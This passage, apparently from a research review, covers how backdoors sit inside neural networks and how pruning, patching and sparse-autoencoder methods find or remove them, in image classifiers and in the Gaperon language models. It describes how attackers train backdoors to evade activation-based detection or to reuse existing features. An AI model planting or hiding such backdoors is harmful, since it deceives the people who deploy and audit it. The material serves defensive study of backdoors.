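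*Temporal Poisoning* reports a similar case in spiking networks, with neurons pruned by dormancy. Its triggers alter only the timing of events in a recording. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, average firing rates in the second-to-last layer identified every poisoned example at a false-alarm rate of 1%, for both of the stronger triggers. Yet pruning that layer's least active neurons left the attack success rate unchanged, so the backdoor did not depend on them. The network had trained on clean data for five passes before poisoned examples were introduced, so it already had working features that the trigger could use. That order of training may have made the backdoor more likely to share features with the normal task.

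### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons without using a trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. They let δ and ξ vary by neuron between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that most increased the loss on clean images. Under the same limit ε, backdoored networks misclassified more images than a clean network did, mostly as the attacker's class, so the changes had in effect set off the backdoor without the trigger.

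Their defense gives every neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and looks for the masks that solve

min over m of [ α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

where *w* and *b* are the weights and biases and *L* is the loss on clean images. The first term rewards masks that preserve clean accuracy. The second rewards masks that leave the network stable under the worst small change to its neurons. The procedure alternates between the two searches. It takes a step that makes δ and ξ more harmful, then a step that adjusts the masks to limit the harm. At the end it prunes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. Wu and Wang used ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2, so the objective gave stability four times the weight of ordinary accuracy.

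With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning lowered the average success rate only to 21.3% and reduced clean accuracy by 2 points. Against a blended trigger, Wu and Wang pruned 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or about 5%. In the original pruning experiments, Liu and colleagues had to prune more than two thirds of a layer to disable the backdoor. The comparison is loose because they pruned only one layer, but it suggests that ranking neurons by activity led them to remove many harmless neurons before the ones that mattered to the backdoor.

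Wu and Wang still assumed, citing Liu and colleagues, that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, and argued that suitable changes to their weights and biases activate them. This works only for some dormant neurons. The neuron in the earlier example was ReLU(5*p* − 4), where *p* is the brightness of a trigger pixel. On a clean image *p* = 0, so the weights contribute nothing, and shrinking the bias by 40% brings it only to −2.4, so the neuron still outputs 0. Another neuron might have a weighted input of 3 on a clean image and a bias of −4. It also outputs 0 at first, but raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8, which activates it.

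The method can therefore expose neurons that clean images activate, as well as neurons that clean images only bring closer to firing. It would miss a perfectly isolated trigger detector, unless changes to earlier neurons altered that detector's input. Its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor is completely separate from how the network processes clean images.

The experiments tested whether the backdoor needed the pruned neurons as a group and whether the classifier could do without them on clean images. They did not show that each pruned neuron responded to the trigger, and Wu and Wang suspected that some were sensitive for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

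They also found that how well pruning removes a backdoor depends on the layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer lowered the attack success rate to 0.43%, with clean accuracy at 99.04%. In the fully connected layer that follows, pruning 150 neurons still left an attack success rate of 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%. The backdoor seems to have relied on a few neurons in the earlier layer and spread across many more in the later one. A backdoor in such a network has no single location, and a defender who examined only the later layer would have concluded that it was heavily entangled with the clean task.

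### How strongly a channel could react

Triggers are usually small, so a channel that detects one must turn a small change in the image into a large change in its output. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) bases a defense on this observation. The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* is the smallest number *K* for which ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. It limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

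The exact constant for a channel deep in a network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. Each layer can stretch a vector by at most a factor σ(W), the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches anything. For channel *k* in layer *l*, the bound is

‖w_k‖ · σ(W_1) · σ(W_2) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k holds the channel's own weights. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights. For a channel with two weights, 3 and 4, the norm is 5, and a change of length 1 in its inputs can move its output by at most 5. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4 the limit is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues pruned every channel whose value was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. The calculation needs no images, clean or triggered.

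To check whether these channels were related to the trigger, they defined the trigger-activated change. They ran each test image through the network with and without the trigger, measured the distance between a channel's two outputs, and averaged the distances over all the images. This differs slightly from the *Neural Cleanse* score, which averages the outputs before taking the difference. If a trigger raises a neuron's output by 4 on half the images and lowers it by 4 on the other half, the difference between the averages is 0, but the trigger-activated change is 4.

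In a network with a patch trigger, a few channels in some layers had extremely large trigger-activated changes, and most of these channels also had abnormally high Lipschitz bounds. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning channels with high bounds lowered the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy by 0.7 points. As Zheng and colleagues lowered the pruning threshold, the attack success rate collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall. The gap between those two thresholds was narrowest for an attack that keeps the correct labels.

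These results are the strongest evidence from the newer methods for a separate set of backdoor channels. In the network with the patch trigger, the outlying channels responded strongly to the trigger, and the backdoor depended on them as a group, while clean classification hardly did. The results provide little evidence about whether these channels are dormant, because neither the Lipschitz bound nor the trigger-activated change measures how active a channel is on clean images.

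### Removing one filter at a time

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured more directly how much the clean task and the backdoor task each need a filter. They set one filter's weights to zero and recorded how much the loss rose on clean images (the clean loss) and on triggered images labeled with the attacker's class (the backdoor loss). A rise in either loss means that the corresponding task uses the filter. They repeated this for filters in shallow and deep layers of networks carrying six different backdoors.

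Some filters raised both losses. Li and colleagues called these hybrid filters, to distinguish them from filters that served only the backdoor, only the clean task, or neither (redundant filters). *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) used the same test on a backdoored network and also found filters that mattered to both tasks. These networks learned their backdoors by standard methods, with no added objective to make the two tasks share filters, so an attacker does not have to engineer the sharing.

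The test can misclassify filters because, as *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* notes, the effects of removing several filters do not simply add up. If either of two filters can carry the trigger alone, removing one changes nothing, so the test classes both as redundant, although removing both would disable the backdoor. Duplication is also common in the clean task. A filter that appears to serve only the backdoor may also help classify clean images, but the test misses this when other filters can take over that role.

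Li and colleagues still treated the two tasks as separable, assuming that a hybrid filter contains some weights for the backdoor and others for the clean task. Even if the weights divide this way, the filter adds their contributions together at each position. Later layers receive only the sum, so the two tasks share a channel.

This assumption led Li and colleagues to their pruning rule. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little to reduce the loss, so filters with large weights tend to be ones the network uses. A filter that also serves the backdoor should then have larger weights than its importance to clean images explains, and most backdoor filters did. The magnitude of a filter's weights is closely related to its Lipschitz bound. Li and colleagues added the comparison with clean importance, which keeps a defender from pruning filters that are large because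 the clean task relies on them.

Their defense first trains the network to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the clean filters and makes the backdoor filters stand out. It then searches for masks that remove large weights while reducing clean accuracy as little as possible, and protects filters that the clean task depends on. Pruning only 30 filters from each network cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 4.0% and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.7 points. Two more elaborate attacks still succeeded 20.4% and 9.7% of the time. Li and colleagues had noticed that such attacks can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are harder to tell from redundant ones.

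Removing 30 filters may interrupt a computation that runs through many more, so the number is a better guide to how many filters the backdoor depends on than to how many take part. The result also depended on the attack. When the attacker had poisoned 5,000 training images with a patch trigger, the defense reduced the attack's success rate to 0.47% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With 250 poisoned images, the success rate was still 10.4% after the defense, and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The backdoor trained on fewer poisoned images was harder to separate from the clean task, which agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that triggered and clean images mix in the network's representations when the poison fraction is low.

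### The same defense in different hands

Fine-pruning became the standard baseline for these newer methods, so several groups have tested it on the same architecture (ResNet-18), the same dataset (CIFAR-10) and mostly the same attacks. The fourth column comes from *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025). The figures are attack success rates after fine-pruning. All of them were above 97% before fine-pruning.

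| Trigger | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.3% | 3.0% | 25.3% | 100% |
| Blended image | 65.4% | 3.2% | 76.4% | 14.0% |
| Slight warping of the image | not tested | 1.0% | 69.7% | 0.8% |
| Different for each image | 20.7% | 21.3% | 39.0% | 0.3% |
| Patch with correct labels | 3.4% | 93.2% | 36.4% | not tested |

Fine-pruning gives inconsistent results against every attack in the table. The groups used different versions of the triggers, trained for different lengths of time and set up the defense differently. Veldanda and Garg had shown that changing the training settings could defeat fine-pruning on one face network, and the table suggests that such differences matter widely. A single test of fine-pruning is therefore weak evidence about where a type of backdoor usually sits.

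The newer criteria have the same problem. Iwahana and colleagues tested several of them against six attacks on each of three datasets. They were presenting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the others carefully. The table gives the average attack success rate after each defense, followed by clean accuracy. Reconstructive neuron pruning, a 2023 method, makes the network unlearn the clean task and then looks for neurons that do not help recover it.

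| Defense | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% / 93.7% | 99.0% / 94.2% | 99.8% / 62.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6% / 93.5% | 65.4% / 94.8% | 33.4% / 58.5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 49.3% / 89.9% | 59.4% / 84.2% | 80.9% / 36.9% |
| Channel Lipschitzness | 29.3% / 75.7% | 52.0% / 80.8% | 1.8% / 52.6% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 62.7% / 93.6% | 14.5% / 87.6% | 11.2% / 53.8% |

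The dormancy-based method had the best average on CIFAR-10, though it was the only one of the four that fine-tuned the network after pruning. Results for the Lipschitz method show how unstable the rankings are. Against the warping trigger on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.6% and clean accuracy of 94.1%. With the same architecture and threshold, Iwahana and colleagues got an attack success rate of 100% and clean accuracy of 10.2%, because the pruned network put practically every image in the attacker's class. In that network, clean classification depended on the channels with outlying weights.

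### A direction instead of a set of neurons

The method that Iwahana and colleagues proposed starts from the last layer before the classifier. The trigger changes the activations there, and the changes in all the neurons together make up one vector. A defender who lacks the trigger cannot measure that vector, so they estimated it. For each class *k*, they found the shortest vector *s* that would move every clean image into that class when added to its activations *z*:

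minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (z + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image

Here w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for the two classes, so the condition requires class *k* to score at least as high as class *j*, ignoring the classifier's constant terms. The attacker's class needed the shortest vector under all six attacks on all three datasets. This fits how a backdoor works, since the trigger has to be able to move any image into that class. The estimated vector also closely resembled the real change activated by the trigger.

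Iwahana and colleagues compared two ways of using the same estimate. They first pruned the neurons with the largest estimated changes. On CIFAR-10, this left an average attack success rate of 46.0% and lowered clean accuracy by three points. They then trained the original network on clean images to give the right answer even after *s* had shifted its activations. The average attack success rate fell to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Treating the backdoor as a feature direction across the layer worked much better than treating it as a list of neurons. The second approach also retrained the whole network, so the difference may not be due to location alone, but the pruning result shows that the neurons with the largest estimated response did not account for the whole backdoor.

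In the traffic-sign network with a patch trigger, pruning by estimated response cut the attack success rate to 0.3%, but fine-tuning on clean images then brought it back to 98.8%. Those images contained no triggers, so they could not have taught the network the backdoor again. If the pruned neurons stayed at zero, the rest of the network must still have been detecting the trigger, and small adjustments to the remaining weights were enough to reconnect it to the attacker's class. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor needed the pruned neurons to work, but it was not stored only in them.

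### Sharing that an attacker trains for

All of this evidence comes from attackers who wanted a working backdoor, and only a few of the more elaborate attacks tried to control which neurons carried it. Tan and Shokri considered an attacker who also controls the training procedure and expects the defender to compare activations. This attacker can penalize the network during training whenever clean and triggered images produce distinguishable activations. The network then learns both the normal task and the backdoor while keeping its activations for the two kinds of image similar.

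In a CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty, pruning by the difference in activation removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen to about 20%, where chance is 10%. Clustering had separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly in all four ordinary networks. In the four networks trained with the penalty, it was close to chance in one and scored 0.18, 0.27 and 0.64 in the others, so the activations had become more alike but not identical. Some difference must remain somewhere in any network with a working backdoor, because the network gives different answers to the same image with and without the trigger.

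The overlap here is deliberate, as it is in the shared-neuron networks that Liu and colleagues built. But an attacker may not need to create the overlap. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor on directions that a network had already learned from its normal task. Fine-pruning could not remove the backdoor without making the network useless.

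## Components that triggers share with normal behaviour in language models

Eggen and colleagues used directions that the network had learned for its normal task in their image backdoor, but they chose those directions deliberately. Researchers can use language models to check whether ordinary poisoning leads to similar reuse, because the output an attacker wants is often one that the model also produces in normal use. For example, a model may write French because of a trigger or because the preceding text is French, and researchers can compare the components involved in the two cases.

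### Activation patching

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

Activation patching measures how much one of these components contributes to a behaviour. It takes three runs of the model:

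1. In the triggered run, the input contains the trigger, and the researcher records the output of every component.
2. In the control run, the researcher replaces the trigger with something harmless or with noise, so the behaviour disappears.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the control run but swaps in one component's recorded output from the triggered run.

If the behaviour returns in the patched run, the patched component carries information about the trigger. Researchers call the first two runs "clean" and "corrupt", although the clean run contains the trigger.

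Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, express the result as a percentage. They take the model's average score for a set of French tokens, subtract its average score for a set of English tokens, and call the difference LD:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_control) / (LD_triggered − LD_control) × 100%

In the experiments, the median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when noise replaced it. A patch that raises LD from −0.9 to about 3.1 recovers 62% of the trigger's effect.

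Patching a component's output from the triggered run into the control run tests whether that component can restore the backdoor behaviour. Researchers can also patch the control output into the triggered run to test whether the behaviour depends on the component. The two tests can give different results when several components carry the same information.

### Ten heads for the trigger, ten for the language

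In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gaperon, a family of French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

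As controls, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. Deleting the trigger would have been a poor control, because a head might respond to any strange Latin phrase. The team took 1,000 English passages, split each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

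To find the trigger heads for French, they gave the model an English opening followed by a real or fake trigger. They then patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output in the fake-trigger run with its average output over the real-trigger runs. The score for head *l* was the change in the log probability of *y*, the first token of the French continuation:

Δ_l = log p(y with head l patched) − log p(y without the patch)

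For example, if patching a head raised the probability of that token from 1% to 10%, the head would score log 10, or about 2.3.

To find the heads that carry French in normal use, they compared French openings with English ones, without triggers. They patched each head's average output for French openings into the English runs and again measured the change in probability. They ran both tests for German too, but only the second for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers.

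At most ten heads stood out in any test, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads on each list. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share *n* heads contain 20 − *n* different heads, so the index is *n*/(20 − *n*).

| Shared heads | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 |
| 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
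| 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| 6 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

In the 8B model, five of the ten trigger heads were also language heads for French (an index of 0.33), and six were for German (0.43). Across all three models, the overlap ranged from three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43). The 8B model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues calculate that the expected index by chance is below 0.01 for every model, and that the probability of sharing five heads by chance is below one in a million.

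However, chance is a lenient baseline, because some heads may strongly affect almost any output and would tend to appear on both lists whatever the behaviour. Comparing these lists with a third, of heads that matter for an unrelated task, would show how much of the overlap is specific to language.

Two other results do suggest that the shared heads have a particular role in choosing the language. Many of the same heads were also found for Italian and Spanish, so they are not a by-product of the triggers. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the most strongly shared head in each model usually produced similar average outputs after a trigger and after text in the same language. The cosine similarity between the two outputs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in every case but one (0.13, for French in the 1B model). Between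 French and German, it was closer to zero.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers "co-opt" existing components. Their experiments show that triggers share components with normal behaviour in the finished models, but not that those components existed before the triggers, because Gaperon learned its languages and its triggers in the same training process.

### What removing the shared heads did

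The ablation results were less consistent. Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For German, this raised perplexity more than removing the same number of random heads in all three models, by about 0.2 to 50, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, removing the shared heads had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models.

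They attribute the difference to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which probably gave the models redundant ways of producing French. If so, the French trigger can use the shared heads without depending on them. The overlap in the larger models then shows which heads carry the French signal, but it doesn't show that disabling those heads would stop the backdoor.

The overlap also does not cover how the model recognizes the trigger. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers at each position in the trigger, they found that the model combined the trigger's information between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Most of the trigger heads in the 8B model were in the top third. The overlap between the two lists therefore mainly concerns how the models produce a language after recognizing the trigger or the language of the text.

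### From Latin phrase to French word

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger, which has three words of three tokens each, through the 8B model. Restoring the triggered activations at all nine positions brought back the French output almost completely from the first layer on. Restoring only the last position brought it back gradually, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's information into that position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%.

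The order of the tokens within each word mattered much more than the order of the words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, but only 69.8% with the words fully reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French. They suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together. Every language model has to assemble words from tokens, so these heads may well do the same for ordinary text, but the experiment did not test this.

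Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish French from English sentences by the model's activations. Through most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered text as English. The trigger's signal was still present, because replacing the activations at the last position with the control activations, at any layer, removed about 95% or more of the effect.

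The probes show only that the signal does not look like French text. Kulumba and colleagues describe it as perpendicular to the model's normal French direction. But in the layers where the signal was best hidden, different pairs of French and English sentences gave inconsistent directions, and they acknowledge that there is no stable French direction to compare it with.

The final MLP turned the signal into French, with a recovery of 62%. Kulumba and colleagues argue that this layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. The probes classified triggered text as French at that point, which supports the argument, but the researchers did not run the patching test on ordinary French.

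### Features that detect and features that control

A head can do several jobs, so the trigger and normal French can share one while using different information inside it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for units smaller than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually holds more directions than the activations have dimensions, to allow for superposition, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

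Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger, such as *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, which switches the output to French, but inactive on ordinary text and on plain requests to translate into the same language. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of triggers it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To test whether the features control the language switch, they removed them from triggered prompts (ablation) to see whether the switch stopped, and added a feature to untriggered prompts (steering) to see whether it began.

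At layer 15 of the 8B model, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream all contained near-perfect detectors, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control. In the best French run, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made 89% of untriggered prompts switch to French. A feature in the attention output also had an F1 of 1.0, but steering with it worked on only 1% of prompts and ablating it had no effect.

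Removing residual-stream features at the same layer cut the rate of triggered German from 92% to zero, but adding such features almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German makes up less than 1% of the training data. But autoencoders trained on text without triggers contained a feature that produced German on 93% of untriggered prompts, and another that produced French on 91%. The model could evidently be steered into German at that layer, so the shortage of German training data is not the whole explanation. The features that respond to the trigger seem to be at least partly different from those that can start German on their own.

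When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from these trigger-free autoencoders, the triggers largely stopped working even before any ablation. Only 16% of triggered prompts still switched to French, and none to German. The backdoor may add a signal that a dictionary learned from ordinary text has no direction for, although generally poor reconstruction could also have disabled the triggers.

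The clearest detectors came from autoencoders trained on data where about 1% of examples contained a trigger, compared with about 0.02% in the normal mix. An auditor who does not know the trigger could not raise the proportion this way. The best detection, ablation and steering figures also come from a search over many settings, so they show what is possible at each site rather than what is typical.

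The French and German triggers shared no detector features in the 1B model. In the 8B model, they shared some in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. So the larger model had learned to use some of the same features to recognize both triggers, not just to produce the output.

### Features shared by different backdoors

Gaperon's two backdoors are closely related, so their overlap could be specific to language switching. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors with very different effects. One made a model comply with harmful requests, and another made it refuse harmless ones. Others produced a fixed threatening sentence, reversed the sentiment of a review, gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, or withheld answers until the user supplied a password.

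They ran the original and the backdoored version of a model on the same triggered prompts and used public sparse autoencoders to find the ten features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, they did this for three backdoors, and five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on backdoors they had not used in the search:

- Suppressing one feature lowered the attack success rate by 96 points for reversed sentiment, 79 for the country trigger and 44 for refusal.
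- Suppressing another lowered it by 100 points for refusal and 81 for the country trigger, but had no effect on reversed sentiment.
- Amplifying a third produced the attacker's behaviour on 89% of untriggered sentiment prompts and 78% of untriggered country prompts, but on only 1% of refusal prompts.

No single feature controlled every backdoor, so "a shared mechanism" somewhat overstates what they have in common. The set of five looks more like a few reusable parts in different combinations.

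The amplification results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Mahmoud and colleagues built a comparison direction from yes/no questions about whether the model was honest, safe and so on, without using any trigger. Adding that direction reversed the sentiment on 100% of untriggered prompts, yet subtracting it reduced the backdoor's success rate by only 3.8 points. Some behaviours are evidently easy to provoke in ways that have little to do with the backdoor, so the suppression results are more informative.

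The method is also biased towards finding that backdoors reuse existing features. The public autoencoders learned their features from the original models, so they might have none for a direction that appeared only with the backdoor. Because the comparison was between a model before and after fine-tuning, some of the changed features may reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues report two exceptions to the pattern. One was a backdoor that they inserted by editing the weights directly. No shared feature lowered its success rate by more than 42 points. The other was an inductive backdoor, which a model generalizes from an association in its training data. They trained the model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli subjects, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features did not reliably affect this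 behaviour, but two other features did, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

### Evidence for separate components

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that a backdoor circuit is separate from a model's normal abilities. They trained on/off switches for a model's neurons to find a small circuit that carries the backdoor and a large one that carries everything else. In an 8B Llama model with a trigger that caused refusals, switching off 0.42% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different set of prompts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%.

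Their figures do not support that conclusion. The backdoor circuit that reproduced the attack on its own contained about 1.7% of the neurons, but the large circuit left out only 0.42%, so at least three quarters of the backdoor circuit must also belong to the large circuit. In a Qwen model, the same calculation with 6.8% and 0.18% gives at least 97%. The overlap remained even though the training objective penalized it. This does not prove that normal tasks use the shared neurons, because the method keeps as many neurons as it can in the large circuit. The results do show that the backdoor depended on a few neurons that the model could largely do without.

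In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of a 3B Qwen model and found unusual attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else that poisoning changed. They compare real and fake triggers within one model, which avoids this problem but cannot show which parts a clean model would also have. An experiment with both comparisons would address both weaknesses.

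The location also varies between backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the learned attention pattern of single heads in critical layers cut attack success by 38% to 60%, whereas no early head in Gaperon accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) traced a backdoor in a 1.5B model to the MLPs in roughly layers 14 to 25, though in only one training run. The backdoors in these two papers came from fine-tuning, Gaperon's came from pre-training, and the tests differed, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

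### Does recognizing the trigger need something new?

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, directly compared a backdoored model with a clean one. They trained a tiny model on lists of positive, negative and neutral words, then fine-tuned it so that one positive word would switch the list to negative words. After the first layer, the activations formed a cluster for each sentiment. The attack gave the trigger word its own separate position, although it was still a positive word. The negative cluster that it led to existed before the attack.

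A model must learn to distinguish the trigger from other input, but it may not need many new components to do so. Lamparth and Reuel found that the backdoor needed the attention heads but could use them unchanged from the clean model. The important changes were in the MLPs and the trigger word's input embeddings. In a larger model with 355 million parameters, freezing any one of four MLPs during poisoned fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 29% to between 12% and 14%. The effect was similar for all four, so training seems to have used whichever parts could still change, though the resulting backdoor was weaker. The backdoor was already weak without freezing, so this result may not hold for stronger ones.

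The weight changes from fine-tuning can be specific enough to identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how to recover a trigger's tokens from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger and appeared as often, but led to normal answers. An improved version of the method recovered the trigger in all twelve cases in a test with three attackers who tried to hide the signal at a different depth.

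Triggers can also leave traces in attention. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) found that a small share of attention heads in backdoored models attended mostly to the trigger, which seldom happened in clean models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports distinctive attention patterns when a trigger is present and uses them to scan for backdoors. Lasnier and colleagues had warned that searching for abnormal activations may miss backdoors that work through normal components. These results are compatible with that warning if recognizing the trigger leaves unusual traces but producing the output does not.

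The detector features in Gaperon were almost inactive on ordinary text, as a dormant neuron would be. But superposition complicates the idea of idle capacity, because it lets a backdoor use an idle direction without using any idle neurons. None of these studies measured how active the neurons behind the trigger features were on clean text, so they do not show how often this happens.

### Behaviour the clean model lacks

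French is a favourable case for reuse because Gaperon writes it well. Gaperon is weaker in German, so the German trigger partly tests whether reuse extends to less developed skills. In the 8B model, this trigger shared six of its ten heads with normal German, compared with five for French, and removing the shared heads did more damage than it did for French. A model with less training in a language may have fewer ways to produce it, so a backdoor would depend more on those it has. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger in the same detail because their measurements were too noisy.

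A backdoor can make a model answer harmful requests by redirecting a behaviour the model already has. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of the request resemble that of a harmless one. The model already answers harmless requests, so the backdoor only needs to create this resemblance. Image classifiers are similar, since the attacker's class is normally one that the network already recognizes.

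The evidence is much thinner for outputs that a clean model could not produce. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor comes closer to this case, because ordinary training does little to make a model produce random tokens, but their experiments measured its behaviour and not its internal components. A secret password would be a stronger test, because the model can already write each character but would have to store the sequence. Researchers could train two copies of a model to respond to the same trigger, one by switching to French and the other by outputting a long random password, and compare both with a copy trained on clean data. If the password backdoor needed more trigger-specific components, and needed more of them as the password grew longer, the reuse of components in Gaperon would depend on the attacker choosing an output the model can already produce.

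## Sparse subnetworks that carry the backdoor

Most of the experiments so far removed part of a network to see whether the backdoor stopped working. Researchers have also asked how small a part of a network can carry the backdoor by itself. The answer helps indicate how much capacity a trigger needs, but not whether that capacity was unused.

### Lottery tickets

In 2018 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can be trained alone to about the same test accuracy as the whole network in a similar number of steps. *Membership Inference Attacks on Lottery Ticket Networks* (2021) reports that the winning ticket can have over 90% fewer parameters than the whole network.

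Researchers find tickets with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights.
2. Train it.
3. Permanently set a fixed share of the remaining weights to zero, starting with those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values and go back to step 2.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining connections, the share left after *n* rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 11% after 10 rounds and 0.05% after 34. Because of the reset, the method tests whether the surviving connections could have learned the task from the start, not whether their trained weights still work after pruning.

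### A subnetwork that keeps the backdoor and loses the task

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted this procedure to backdoors. They assumed the defender has no clean data, so they trained on poisoned data in every round. They also skipped the reset after the final pruning step so they could measure the remaining weights at their trained values.

The main example was ResNet-20s, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 patch in the upper right corner of 1% of the training images, which were all assigned to class 1. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate both stayed close to those of the full network until pruning had removed about 90% of the weights. They diverged once it had removed more than 99%. With 0.05% of the weights left (about 135 of the roughly 270,000 in a standard-size ResNet-20), a subnetwork had an attack success rate of 94.49%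 and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With a grey patch instead of a coloured one, the equivalent subnetwork appeared after pruning had removed more than 99.97% of the weights.

Chen and colleagues call this subnetwork the winning Trojan ticket. To find it without knowing the trigger, they compared each pruned network with a copy that they had fine-tuned for ten steps on the same poisoned data. Let *m* be the mask of zeros and ones that pruning produces, θ the trained weights and θ⁽ᵏ⁾ the weights after *k* steps of fine-tuning. The Trojan score is

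S = max over α of E(α · m⊙θ + (1 − α) · m⊙θ⁽ᵏ⁾) − ½ [E(m⊙θ) + E(m⊙θ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

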